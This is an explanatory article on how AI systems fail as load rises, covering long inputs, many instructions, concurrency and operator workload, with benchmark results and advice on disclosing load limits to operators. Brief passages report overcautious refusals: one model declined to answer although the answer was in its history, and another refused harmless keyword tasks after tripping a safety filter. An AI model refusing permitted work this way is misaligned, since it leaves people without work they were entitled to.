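# Load-dependent failure in AI systems and how to disclose it to operators

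## What load is and how it can make an AI system fail

The load on an AI system is how much the system must handle at once, counted in units such as words of text, instructions, tasks, objects in an image or requests per minute. A load-dependent failure is an error or delay that becomes more likely as the load rises, even though the system could handle each item alone. Suppose an emergency service uses an assistant to sort incoming reports by urgency. The assistant sorts five reports correctly, but when given fifty, it returns a tidy list of forty-nine, omitting a report it would have sorted correctly if given only that one.

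Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, measured a similar effect in hospital work. They gave language models (AI systems that read and write text) batches that mixed three kinds of task: finding research abstracts, copying fields out of discharge notes and calculating drug doses. When one model worked through a whole batch, it got 73.1% of the tasks right in batches of five and 16.6% in batches of eighty, averaged over four models. When a controlling program sent each task to its own worker, accuracy was 90.6% at five and 65.3% at eighty. Each worker also had only one tool to choose from, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap grew from 17 percentage points to 49 as the batches grew. The four models were small or already old, but a much stronger one also lost accuracy. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026),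 in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, took hard science questions that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had answered correctly three times out of three and put ten of them in one prompt. Accuracy fell by about 7 points.

### Five kinds of load

**Input length** is the size of a single request. Language models measure it in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model's context window is the most tokens it can take into account at once, including its answer. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* gives a window of 1 million tokens for the company's current models and warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. An input can therefore fit in the window and still be too long for the model to handle reliably.

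**Input density** is the number of relevant items in an input of a given size, such as aircraft in a sector of airspace or people in a photograph. Longer inputs usually hold more items, so researchers have to vary length and the number of items separately to distinguish their effects. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wang and Sun kept the length of a text fixed and increased the number of changing values a model had to track. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two values to below 5% with 46. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) describes the opposite test. Success rates hardly changed when the number of items stayed fixed and each one was padded with irrelevant sentences, from about 136 tokens to 326 on average.

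**The number of instructions or tasks** is how many things the system must do with the input. A request for a summary may include one instruction or thirty, on length, tone, layout and forbidden words. Li and colleagues offer one explanation of why models can fail when given many tasks together. The models they tested wrote less reasoning per task when several tasks shared a prompt. The median estimate was that each of ten tasks would get about 29% of the reasoning it gets alone. The models could still do tasks that needed little reasoning, but they tended to fail at those that needed a lot.

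**Concurrency** is the number of requests or tasks a system is serving at the same time. A short question that was answered quickly yesterday may take longer today because thousands of other people are using the service. Servers process requests together in groups called batches to save time and money. Batching can also change the answers, though not necessarily for the worse. A forum post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, explains that some of the arithmetic for a request comes out slightly differently depending on the size of its batch. Willison (2025) quotes research that identifies this varying load as the main reason the same question can get different answers.

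**Requests for human help** put load on operators, the people who supervise a running system and can take over from it. One driverless car that occasionally asks an operator to confirm a decision adds little load. If a whole fleet meets the same problem in the same hour, requests can arrive faster than the staff can answer them, even if each one is easy. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports this happening during a blackout in San Francisco.

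### The load curve and the load limit

A load curve gives the success rate at each level of load. Chen and colleagues plotted load curves for 16 models on eight simple tasks, such as counting the positive reviews in a list. They used only items that every model had got right when given one at a time, and raised the number of items from 2 to 2,000. Every model's success rate fell slightly up to somewhere between 20 and 100 items, dropped noticeably above 200, and was below 20% at 2,000.

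Jaroslawicz and colleagues, whose work Kutomanov reviews, found that as the number of instructions increases, some models stay almost flawless up to a critical point and then get worse quickly, while others lose accuracy steadily from the start. Someone who uses a model of the first kind gets little warning before its accuracy drops.

The load limit is the highest load at which a system still meets a stated success rate, and it should be reported with its uncertainty. The success rate must be included because a deployer (the organisation that puts a system to use and employs or instructs its operators) who needs 99% will get a lower limit from the same data than one who accepts 90%. Kutomanov estimated a limit for GPT-4o mini, an older and small OpenAI model, by asking it to swap words in a meaningless text according to a list of rules. The model could handle about 37 or 38 rules while making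 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word needed replacing, the limit was only 18 or 19 rules. A limit for one kind of load can therefore depend on how much of another kind is present, and anyone who quotes the limit should also state the amount of the other load.

Operators should not treat a model's context window as its load limit, because the window is only a technical maximum. Kutomanov gives the example of GPT-4, which had a 128,000-token window but stayed above the quality threshold of one standard test only up to 64,000 tokens.

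### The independent-errors baseline

Even when load does not lower accuracy on each item, a longer list is more likely to contain an error. If a system gets each item right with probability *p*, and errors on different items are independent, it gets all *n* items right with probability *p*ⁿ. This is the independent-errors baseline. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) applies the formula to outputs with many parts, such as a bill of materials, where a list of ten items at 90% accuracy each is entirely right only about 35% of the time. At 99% accuracy per item, a system gets all of 50 items right about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61) and all of 100 about 37% of the time.

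| Success rate per item | All of 5 right | All of 10 right | All of 50 right | All of 100 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A success rate of 99% on one item therefore falls to 61% on a whole batch of fifty without any item becoming more likely to fail. The fifty items produce half an error on average, whether they are sent together or one by one.

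Now suppose that the same system gets all fifty right only 30% of the time. If each item still failed 1% of the time, at most 50% of the batches could contain an error, however the errors were arranged. The error rate per item must therefore have risen, which means that load is doing harm and that smaller batches would probably help. (A result between 50% and 61% is weaker evidence, because errors that happened to be spread evenly over the batches could also cause it.) Li and colleagues found harm of this sort, with accuracy on the combined tasks falling by much more than the error rates of the separate tasks would predict.

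This reasoning works only when no item depends on the answer to another. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) reports a test in which later steps used the results of earlier ones. Accuracy would have been 0.36 if errors were independent, but it was 0.161 because a wrong value also caused errors in the steps that relied on it. This could have happened even if load made no single step harder.

A system can also do better than the baseline when its errors fall in the same tasks. In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), most models with three constraints on their answer kept about a third of the success rate they had with one. A model that succeeded 41% of the time with one constraint would then succeed roughly 14% of the time with three, twice the baseline of 7%. Failures clustered in the harder tasks, which left more of the others fully correct.

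Because of bunching, a score that matches the baseline does not prove that load is harmless either. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints. Averaged over the models, they met a single constraint 70.7% of the time, which gives a baseline of about 6% for eight constraints (0.707^8). They met all eight 5.7% of the time, close to the baseline, even though the success rate for each constraint had dropped to 40.7%. This is probably because the average mixes weak models with a few strong ones that supply most of the perfect answers. A safer check is to test one model at a time and compare its success rate per item when the item is given alone and when it is given under load.

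### Visible and silent failures

Some failures are visible to the operator as a refusal, an error message, a long delay or an outage. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists codes for an overloaded service (529), a customer who has hit a rate limit (429) and a request that has timed out (504). A prompt longer than the context window also gets an error. In the hospital experiment, many of the large batches for two of the models stopped early and returned no usable answer. Visible failures waste time, but the operator knows that something is wrong and can try again or do the work by hand.

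A silent failure is a wrong or incomplete result that comes with no error message or other warning. In *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong*, Ahmed, Dunaev and colleagues (2026) show why silent failures should be counted separately. They trained small models to turn pizza orders into structured data and classified each result as correct, silently wrong, unreadable by the ordering software, or refused. One model was correct on nearly the same share of orders in two output formats (85.8% and 87.5%), but its silent error rate was 10.3% in one format and 4.5% in the other.

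High load can produce many silent failures. Chen and colleagues found 171 runs in which a model answered for some of the items and left out the rest, almost always with 500 items or more. The model suggested working in smaller batches in only 27 of those runs. A program that counts the answers would catch the gap, but a person skimming a list of several hundred might not. Counting does not help when the output is a single word. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models which of two labels was more common among 2,000 items and told them to evaluate every item. They then read the written reasoning behind 222 wrong answers. In 72% of cases, the reasoning mainly covered items from the beginning of the list and typically stopped within the first 200. Written reasoning is not a complete record of what a model computes, but a user who saw only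 the one-word answer would have had no sign of a problem.

Automatic tests may not catch silent failures either. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) reviews eight weeks of such failures, from all causes, in one live AI system. Thousands of tests had prevented none of the new kinds of incident, and the best detector was a person reading the output.

### Load, difficulty and unfamiliar input

Some items are so hard that the system would get them wrong even on a quiet day, so an error during a busy hour is not always a load-dependent failure. Li et al. and Chen et al. therefore first removed every item that the models could not solve alone.

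The effect of load is harder to separate from the effect of task difficulty when the load consists of instructions, because several demands on the same text can create a new, more difficult task. Kutomanov cites a rule that limits each line of computer code to 79 characters. Two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, followed it 97% and 99% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% and 20% of the time alongside five other style rules. These figures don't show how much of the drop comes from the number of rules and how much from the difficulty of satisfying them all in one piece of code.

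Unfamiliar input is another separate cause of failure. The pizza models refused between 2% and 10% of genuine orders, and almost every refused order contained a word missing from the training data, often in a greeting or a story about the party. The models received one order at a time, so load did not cause these refusals. Engineers of automated vehicles and similar machines call the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as roads, weather and speed, its operational design domain. A car can be overloaded within its domain, or be outside its domain under little load, as on an empty street. The distinction matters because smaller batches reduce load but do little to help with a hard or unfamiliar item.

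### Why a score measured at low load can mislead an operator

Developers often release a model with a system card, a document that reports the model's tests, abilities and limits. Li and colleagues point out that common benchmarks still test models one task at a time. An operator who reads "99% accuracy" in a system card may expect the output to be right almost every time. But if the work arrives in batches of fifty, about 39% of the batches will contain at least one error even if load doesn't raise the error rate, and more will if it does.

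Averaging scores over many loads hides how performance changes with load. In Chen and colleagues' counting experiment, GPT-5 had the best overall score, 81.8%, averaged over lists of very different lengths, but no model exceeded 40% on lists of 1,000 items or more. The average is too low an estimate for a list of ten items and far too high for a list of a thousand.

Experience can mislead in the same way. An operator who has watched a system work well through many quiet shifts has learned how it performs under light load, and has little reason to check it more closely when a busy hour begins. A busy hour is also a bad time to discover a silent failure, because handover, the transfer of a task from the system to a person, includes the time the person needs to understand the situation. Fifty open reports take longer to understand than five.

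## Experiments with longer inputs

To find out whether length alone causes errors, researchers change the amount of other text while keeping the question and the facts needed to answer it the same. The simplest design is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a document about something else (the haystack) and asks a question that only the needle answers. Because the needle stays the same, it can't explain why a model answers correctly when the haystack is short and wrongly when it is long.

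Lengthening an input can accidentally change more than its length. A longer haystack is more likely to contain a second sentence that seems to answer the question, and the needle may end up in a different part of the input. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 language models, controlled for both. The researchers searched the haystacks for the ten passages closest to each question and read them to make sure none answered it. They tested eight input lengths, with the needle at eleven positions in each.

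### Early tests

By 2025 leading models had near-perfect scores on the original needle test, but this did not show that length had stopped mattering, because the question and the needle share words and a model can find the answer much as a word search would. RULER, a set of tests that Nvidia researchers published in 2024, added harder tasks, such as finding several needles or following a chain of variables. It is the source of the 64,000-token limit for GPT-4 mentioned earlier.

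NoLiMa (2025) removed the words shared by the question and the needle, which is the sentence the model has to find in the input. In one example, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle is a sentence stating that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. Connecting the two requires the knowledge that the museum is in Helsinki. Scores dropped significantly as the input grew. Chroma points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-needle pairs require such outside knowledge, so the test measures knowledge and search together.

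### What Chroma found

Chroma works on retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause problems, but it published the code for its experiments so that others can repeat them. The models it tested date from mid-2025 or earlier and include GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Qwen3 models. Newer models have replaced them, so the patterns in the results are more useful today than the size of any one drop in performance.

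The first experiment varied how closely the needle resembled the question. The researchers wrote eight needles for a haystack of essays and eight for a haystack of research papers. To score resemblance, they turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how closely the two lists point in the same direction (1 means the same direction). In the essays, the scores ran from 0.445 to 0.775. Models did well on even the least similar pairs when the input was short, so those pairs were not too hard in themselves. As the input grew, however, accuracy fell faster on them than on more similar pairs. This matters because people who search a long document often don't know its exact wording.

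The next experiment added distractors, which are sentences on the same topic as the question that don't answer it. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The needle said to write every week, while one distractor gave a college professor's advice and another gave the classmate's worst advice. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with input length. Some distractors lowered accuracy much more than others. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to say that they could find no answer, which an operator can notice. The GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer, with no sign that they had failed.

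The text around the needle also mattered. When the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order, all 18 models did better on average than with the original text. This is surprising, since a stray sentence ought to stand out more in a coherent essay. The effect of the haystack's topic was less clear, and the two topics tested are too few to establish a general rule. In the essays, models found needles about research papers more easily than needles about writing, but in the research papers the needle's topic hardly mattered.

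A fourth experiment came closer to ordinary use. It used 306 questions from the LongMemEval benchmark about earlier conversations between a user and an assistant, such as how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. Each model answered once with the whole history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did clearly better with the short version. Letting models reason before they answered improved both scores but didn't close the gap. The Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history didn't give the dates of the workshop and the planting, although it did.

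A model given the full history must find the relevant parts and then reason about them, so the experiment can't show which step failed. It does show what a deployer gains by selecting the right passages first, provided the selection is as good as the one the researchers prepared by hand.

The last experiment used a very simple copying task. The researchers gave each model a word repeated up to 10,000 times, with one different word somewhere in the sequence, and asked for an exact copy. They scored each copy by the number of single-character edits needed to match the original. All the models got worse as the text grew. Some kept repeating the word until they reached their output limit, and others stopped too early. When the input reached around 500 to 750 words, Gemini models began to produce words that weren't in it. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed a break and might go to the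 beach.

This experiment doesn't isolate input length, because the answer grows with the input and a model reads its own output as it writes. The scores also exclude cases where a model didn't attempt the task, which Chroma counts separately. GPT-4.1 refused 2.55% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4 refused 2.89%. These would still be failures for an operator, although the operator could see them.

### Why length might cause errors

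Chroma measured answers and didn't try to explain them. There are four common explanations, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The first concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how much each token in the input counts. It gives each token a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, so every extra token takes a share. If the needle is a single token with a score of 10 and the *n* other tokens each score 0, the needle's weight is e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + *n*), which is about 96% with 1,000 other tokens, 18% with 100,000 and 2% with a million. A model can make up for this by scoring the needle higher, and a real model runs many such calculations in parallel, so the example shows only why length could be a problem. The shuffling experiment suggests that length isn't the only cause, because models performed differently on shuffled and unshuffled haystacks that contained the same sentences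 and almost the same number of tokens.

Interference from similar items has stronger support, because Chroma deliberately added distractors and accuracy fell. Chroma also describes a test called Latent List, in which a model must work out the result of a fixed number of operations on a list in computer code. Padding the code with operations that cancel each other out lowered performance more than padding it with print commands, which don't change the list, so the content of the padding can matter as much as its length.

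The evidence on position is mixed. In Chroma's needle test, the needle's position made no notable difference. But when models copied a series of repeated words with one odd word in it, they placed the odd word most accurately if it came near the beginning, especially in longer texts. The models that Chen and colleagues asked to judge 2,000 items also concentrated on the start of the list. Position may matter more when a model has to work through the whole input than when it has to find one sentence.

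The fourth explanation is that very long texts are rare in training, so models get little practice with them. The evidence is only indirect. Chroma had to use a special method to extend the Qwen models' limit from 32,768 tokens to 131,072, so the longest inputs in its tests were well beyond what those models handle without it. Scores on long inputs have also risen sharply between model generations, which would fit better training, but developers change many other things too.

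### The eight-needle test

Newer tests try to make retrieval hard enough to separate the best models. One of the most widely quoted is MRCR v2 (multi-round co-reference resolution), which OpenAI publishes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 explains how its hardest version works:

1. The model receives a long conversation in which a user keeps asking for pieces of writing and an assistant supplies them.
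2. Eight of the requests are identical. The user may ask eight times for a poem about the same subject and get a different poem each time.
3. At the end, the user asks for one of the eight by its place in the order, such as the fourth poem.
4. A program measures how closely the model's answer matches the correct text, from 0 to 1, and averages the results over all the conversations.

The test combines length with interference, because the model has to tell eight similar items apart and count them in order. The number of matching requests stays at eight as the conversation grows, so it is a fairer test of length than one where the task grows too. Partly correct text earns partial credit, so a score of 92% doesn't mean 92% of the answers were perfect.

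Anthropic gives scores for its own models and some competitors' models. The blog CodingFleet reproduces other scores from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* adds scores for two later models.

| Model | 128,000–256,000 tokens | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.8% | – | 18.5% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.4% | – | 24.5% | Anthropic |
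| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | – | 78.3% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3% | 57.5% | 36.6% | CodingFleet |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | – | 26.3% | CodingFleet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2% | – | 32.2% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 81.5% | 74.0% | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5% | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0% | 96.3% | OpenAI |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the testers used different settings. The Opus 4.6 scores are averages of five trials in which the model could use up to 64,000 tokens for reasoning. At its maximum effort setting, where the model decides how long to reason, it scored 93.0% and 76.0%. The figures for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are the best that each achieved at any effort setting, so a customer who uses a cheaper setting may see lower scores. Results for the same model can also differ between testers. In the shortest range shown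 here, outside testers measured 63.9% for GPT-5.2, while OpenAI had reported 70.0%.

Models that score alike on shorter inputs can differ widely on the longest ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were within three points of each other on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens, but 48 points apart on the longest inputs. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both scored about 90% between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead between 64,000 and 128,000, but GPT-5.5 scored twice as high at the longest lengths. A deployer who tests a model on medium-length documents can't assume that the results will hold for long ones.

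### The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

Newer models do not always handle long inputs better. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026 and called a direct upgrade to Opus 4.6, scored lower than Opus 4.6 on the eight-needle test. The score fell from about 92% to 59% on the shorter inputs and from 78% to 32% on the longest.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi suggests that Opus 4.6 got its high score from a very large reasoning budget, which Opus 4.7 doesn't support. That can't be the full explanation, because Opus 4.6 did just as well when it set its own reasoning length. Opus 4.7 may still have reasoned less, and thezvi links several of its other weak results to shorter reasoning.

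A change in how the model splits text into tokens could also have contributed to the fall to 59%, but it adds far too little length to account for it. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.7, migration advice* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the same input can produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens. A text of 256,000 tokens could therefore grow to about 346,000, but Opus 4.6 still scored 78% on inputs of more than 500,000 tokens.

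Opus 4.7 got worse at only some tasks that involve long inputs. It improved on most of GraphWalks, a test of reasoning over long inputs. thezvi also quotes a user who found it much better than Opus 4.6 for coding and had worked with 400,000 to 500,000 tokens without trouble, though that is a single report. The cause of the drop remains unclear. The practical lesson for deployers is to measure the load limit again after every upgrade, on the kind of task the model will do.

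### Finding a passage and reasoning over many

GPT-6 Astra scores close to the maximum on the eight-needle test. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, comments that OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems with long inputs. That seems fair for retrieval, but each question in the test has its answer in one place, and many real tasks require a model to combine facts from across a document.

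GraphWalks tests this with a long list of one-way links between points, whose names are meaningless strings of letters and digits. In the easier version, the model has to name every point that links directly to a given one (its "parents"). In the harder version, called breadth-first search, it starts from a random point and has to name all the points exactly *N* links away. To find the points two links away, it must find every link that leaves the starting point, and then every link that leaves each point it reached. The links may be anywhere in the input, and if the model misses one early on, it also misses the points beyond it.

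The score, F1, combines precision (*P*), the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall (*R*), the share of the correct points that the model found. The formula is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). If there are four correct points and the model gives five answers, three of them correct, then *P* is 0.6, *R* is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives these results:

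| Model | Search, 256,000 tokens | Search, 1 million tokens | Parents, 256,000 tokens | Parents, 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.1% | 16.3% | 95.4% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.9% | 40.3% | 93.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 45.4% | 90.1% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 99.3% | 83.3% |

The GPT-5.5 figures come from OpenAI. Anthropic corrected the scoring and reworded an ambiguous instruction for its own models, so the two companies' results are only roughly comparable.

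A high retrieval score is a poor guide to how well a model will reason over an input of the same length. On inputs of up to a million tokens, Opus 4.6 scored 76% to 78% on the eight-needle retrieval test but 16.3% on the GraphWalks search, which tests reasoning. The gap was smaller for GPT-5.5, which scored 74.0% and 45.4%.

Part of the drop in GraphWalks scores comes from the task itself. Chroma notes that a longer input in this test means a larger network to search, so length and difficulty rise together. The scores therefore don't measure the effect of length alone. They are still relevant to anyone whose longer documents contain more to work through, such as an accountant with a year of transactions instead of a month's.

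The Opus 4.6 results are another case of an average that hides the effect of load. The model's system card gave its search score in the "1M" category as 38.7%, but half of the problems in that category were only about 256,000 tokens long. The model scored 61.1% on those problems and 16.3% on the million-token ones, so the published average was more than twice its score on million-token inputs.

Reasoning over long inputs is improving too. Opus 4.8 scored 68.1% on the longest searches, four times as high as Opus 4.6 a few months earlier, but still 18 points below its score on the shorter ones. The long-input results in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra cover only the eight-needle test, so they don't show whether Astra can reason across a million tokens as well as it can find a passage in them.

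### Long sessions and compaction

When a model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools such as web search or a code editor, each search result, error message and file adds to its input. A session that starts with a short request can fill the context window within hours, and the user may not notice.

The usual remedy is compaction. When the input reaches a set length, the model summarizes the work so far, and the system replaces the earlier text with that much shorter summary. Anthropic used this method when it tested Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. It triggered compaction at 50,000 tokens, a small part of the model's window, and let the model use up to 10 million tokens in total. Raising that limit from 1 million to 10 million helped substantially on very hard questions. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't benefit from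 a higher limit, so compaction seems to work only if the model can make good use of its own summaries.

These tests don't show how much of the gain comes from a shorter input and how much from more tokens to work with. DeepSearchQA, a test in which models search the web to compile complete lists of answers, offers a smaller clue. Anthropic reran it for older models with a 1-million-token budget and no compaction, and says this is why they scored slightly lower than before.

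OpenAI says that each compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, can lose details about why a fix failed or how part of a program behaves. Suppose an agent finds that a repair breaks a program's payment page. If the summary records only that the agent tried the repair, the agent may try it again a few hours later. Losing a requirement is worse, because the agent can finish the job without meeting it and give no sign that anything is missing. Repeated compaction adds to the risk, since each new summary draws on the one before.

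OpenAI has introduced an alternative for Astra in Codex, its coding tool. The model keeps notes that carry over from one context window to the next, and can search the full text of earlier windows for details missing from the notes. This preserves the information, but the model will still miss those details unless it searches for them. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 is better than its predecessor at keeping notes in files during long projects.

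How a system manages its memory may affect results a great deal. Willison reports that on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether models can work out how unfamiliar environments behave, Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's setup and 62.7% with the standard one. OpenAI's setup used compaction and also kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next, so this comparison can't separate their effects. It shows that a score depends on both the model and the software around it, so a deployer who uses different software may get a very different result.

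Agents can make progress on some long projects even when their context is cleared between sessions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code it can't read. The agent worked in five episodes, each starting with an empty context window of up to 1 million tokens, and carried over only the code it had written. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one episode and 93% after five. The code served as a record of earlier work, with no summary to distort it. But the five episodes also gave the agent five times as many tokens to use, and the scores don't show whether it made more mistakes as each window filled up.

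A team of agents can also keep each input short by dividing the work. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had one agent hand out parts of each BrowseComp question to others, each with its own context window of 200,000 tokens. The team answered 86.8% correctly, 2.8 points more than the best single agent. With Opus 4.8, the same arrangement scored 88.5%, against 84.3% for one agent. These gains are much smaller than those that Klang and colleagues found in hospital work, probably because the single agents here were stronger and used compaction. The teams also used more tokens in total, even though each input was shorter.

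## Experiments with many instructions or tasks in one prompt

A hundred one-line rules take up roughly a thousand tokens, which is a small input for a modern model, but the model may still miss some of them. Researchers test this kind of load either by asking for one piece of writing that must follow many instructions or by putting many separate tasks in the same prompt.

### Keyword tests and the three curve shapes

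Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, introduced IFScale, a test with up to 500 instructions. The model must write a business report, and each instruction is to include one exact word, such as "accountability". The researchers took the words from annual reports that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They raised the number of instructions from 10 to 500 in steps of 10 and ran each of 20 models five times at every step. A program searched the reports for exact matches, so "accountable" didn't count as "accountability".

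At 500 instructions the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9% of the words, so about 155 were missing or in the wrong form. The researchers sorted the load curves into three shapes. These are the average shares of words that two models of each kind included:

| Model | Curve shape | 10 words | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | threshold | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
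| Gemini 2.5 Pro | threshold | 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | linear | 98.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | linear | 100% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | exponential | 98.0% | 78.0% | 43.4% | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | exponential | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

In a threshold curve, accuracy stays close to 100% up to some point, then falls quickly and varies more from run to run. In a linear curve, it falls fairly steadily. In an exponential curve, it drops steeply at first and then levels off, usually at 7% to 15%. The names are approximate. For example, GPT-4.1's accuracy did not fall between 10 and 50 words.

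The curves differ in shape, so a comparison at one load can mislead. At 250 words, o3 was 13 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but at 500 it was 6 points behind.

Under heavy load, the models mostly left out required keywords rather than using the wrong form. With 500 keywords, Llama 4 Scout omitted words about 35 times as often as it used the wrong form. Another model still graded most models' reports as coherent, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that keywords were missing. The main exceptions were OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. With 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword.

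The order of the instructions mattered most at moderate loads. With 150 to 200 instructions, models broke those in the last third of the list noticeably more often than those in the first third. Above 300 instructions, this difference mostly disappeared because the models failed throughout the list. Putting the most important rules first may therefore help with a long list but not with an extremely long one.

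Response times suggest that some models did less reasoning at high loads. At medium effort, o4-mini took 12 seconds with 10 words and 436 seconds with 250, but only 29 seconds with 500, where its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 34.4%. The researchers didn't test the cause, and response times also depend on how busy the server is.

### Newer models on the keyword test

These results are out of date for the strongest models. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports repeating the test in May 2026. Arize sells software for monitoring AI systems, so it has an interest in the subject, but it published its code and data. It first reran three of the original models and got similar curves, which differed from the originals by under 3 points at low loads and about 10 points at 500 words.

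Newer models included all 500 words, and Arize had to expand the vocabulary to 10,000 words before it saw a clear decline. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very well up to that length. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half the words on a 5,000-word list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words on lists of around 750 and missed nearly half the words on a 2,000-word list.

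The kinds of failure had changed too. Opus 4.7 often refused to answer, probably because chance combinations of harmless words set off a safety filter. On the longest lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output budget on reasoning and returned little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that it couldn't fit thousands of required words into a coherent report. An operator can see these failures more easily than a missing word, although GPT-5.5's explanation may come after pages of normal text.

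### Answers that must obey every rule

A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words still lacks about 50 of them. Those omissions may not matter in a report, but in some other tasks a single broken rule makes the whole answer useless, as when another program rejects a badly formatted file.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, counted only answers that broke no rule at all. Models had to write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five of the rules were always the same: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a required first word, a required closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The others told the model to include or avoid particular words. A program checked them all. Each figure here comes from 160 essays:

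| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

With 120 or 160 rules, no model produced a single essay that obeyed them all.

Eliav also tested whether changing the rules' format or position would help. Using headed lists, plain text, prose or a table made little difference to most models. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often returned a fragment of what looked like its own rule-checking instead of an essay when given 40 or more rules in prose or a table. Position mattered more, but no position was best for every model. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) to the user's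 message raised the share of rules that Haiku followed by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini's by 8.7. A deployer who moves a rule list should therefore test the model again.

Models fail at much lower instruction counts when the rules are harder. Vasileva used 36 kinds of constraint, and a prompt might require an essay with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e" and no word longer than eight letters. A program filtered out combinations that no text could satisfy. GPT-5.5 fell below 50% fully correct answers at seven constraints and Claude Opus 4.7 at six. Twelve of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. Because a model that could include thousands of keywords struggled with seven of these constraints, a limit on the number of instructions means little unless it also specifies the kind of instruction.

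Rules about structure, such as the number of paragraphs or the lengths of sentences, lost about twice as much of their original success rate per added constraint as rules about words. Models had the most trouble with rules they had to track throughout an answer. Their success rate on some simple yes-or-no choices hardly fell.

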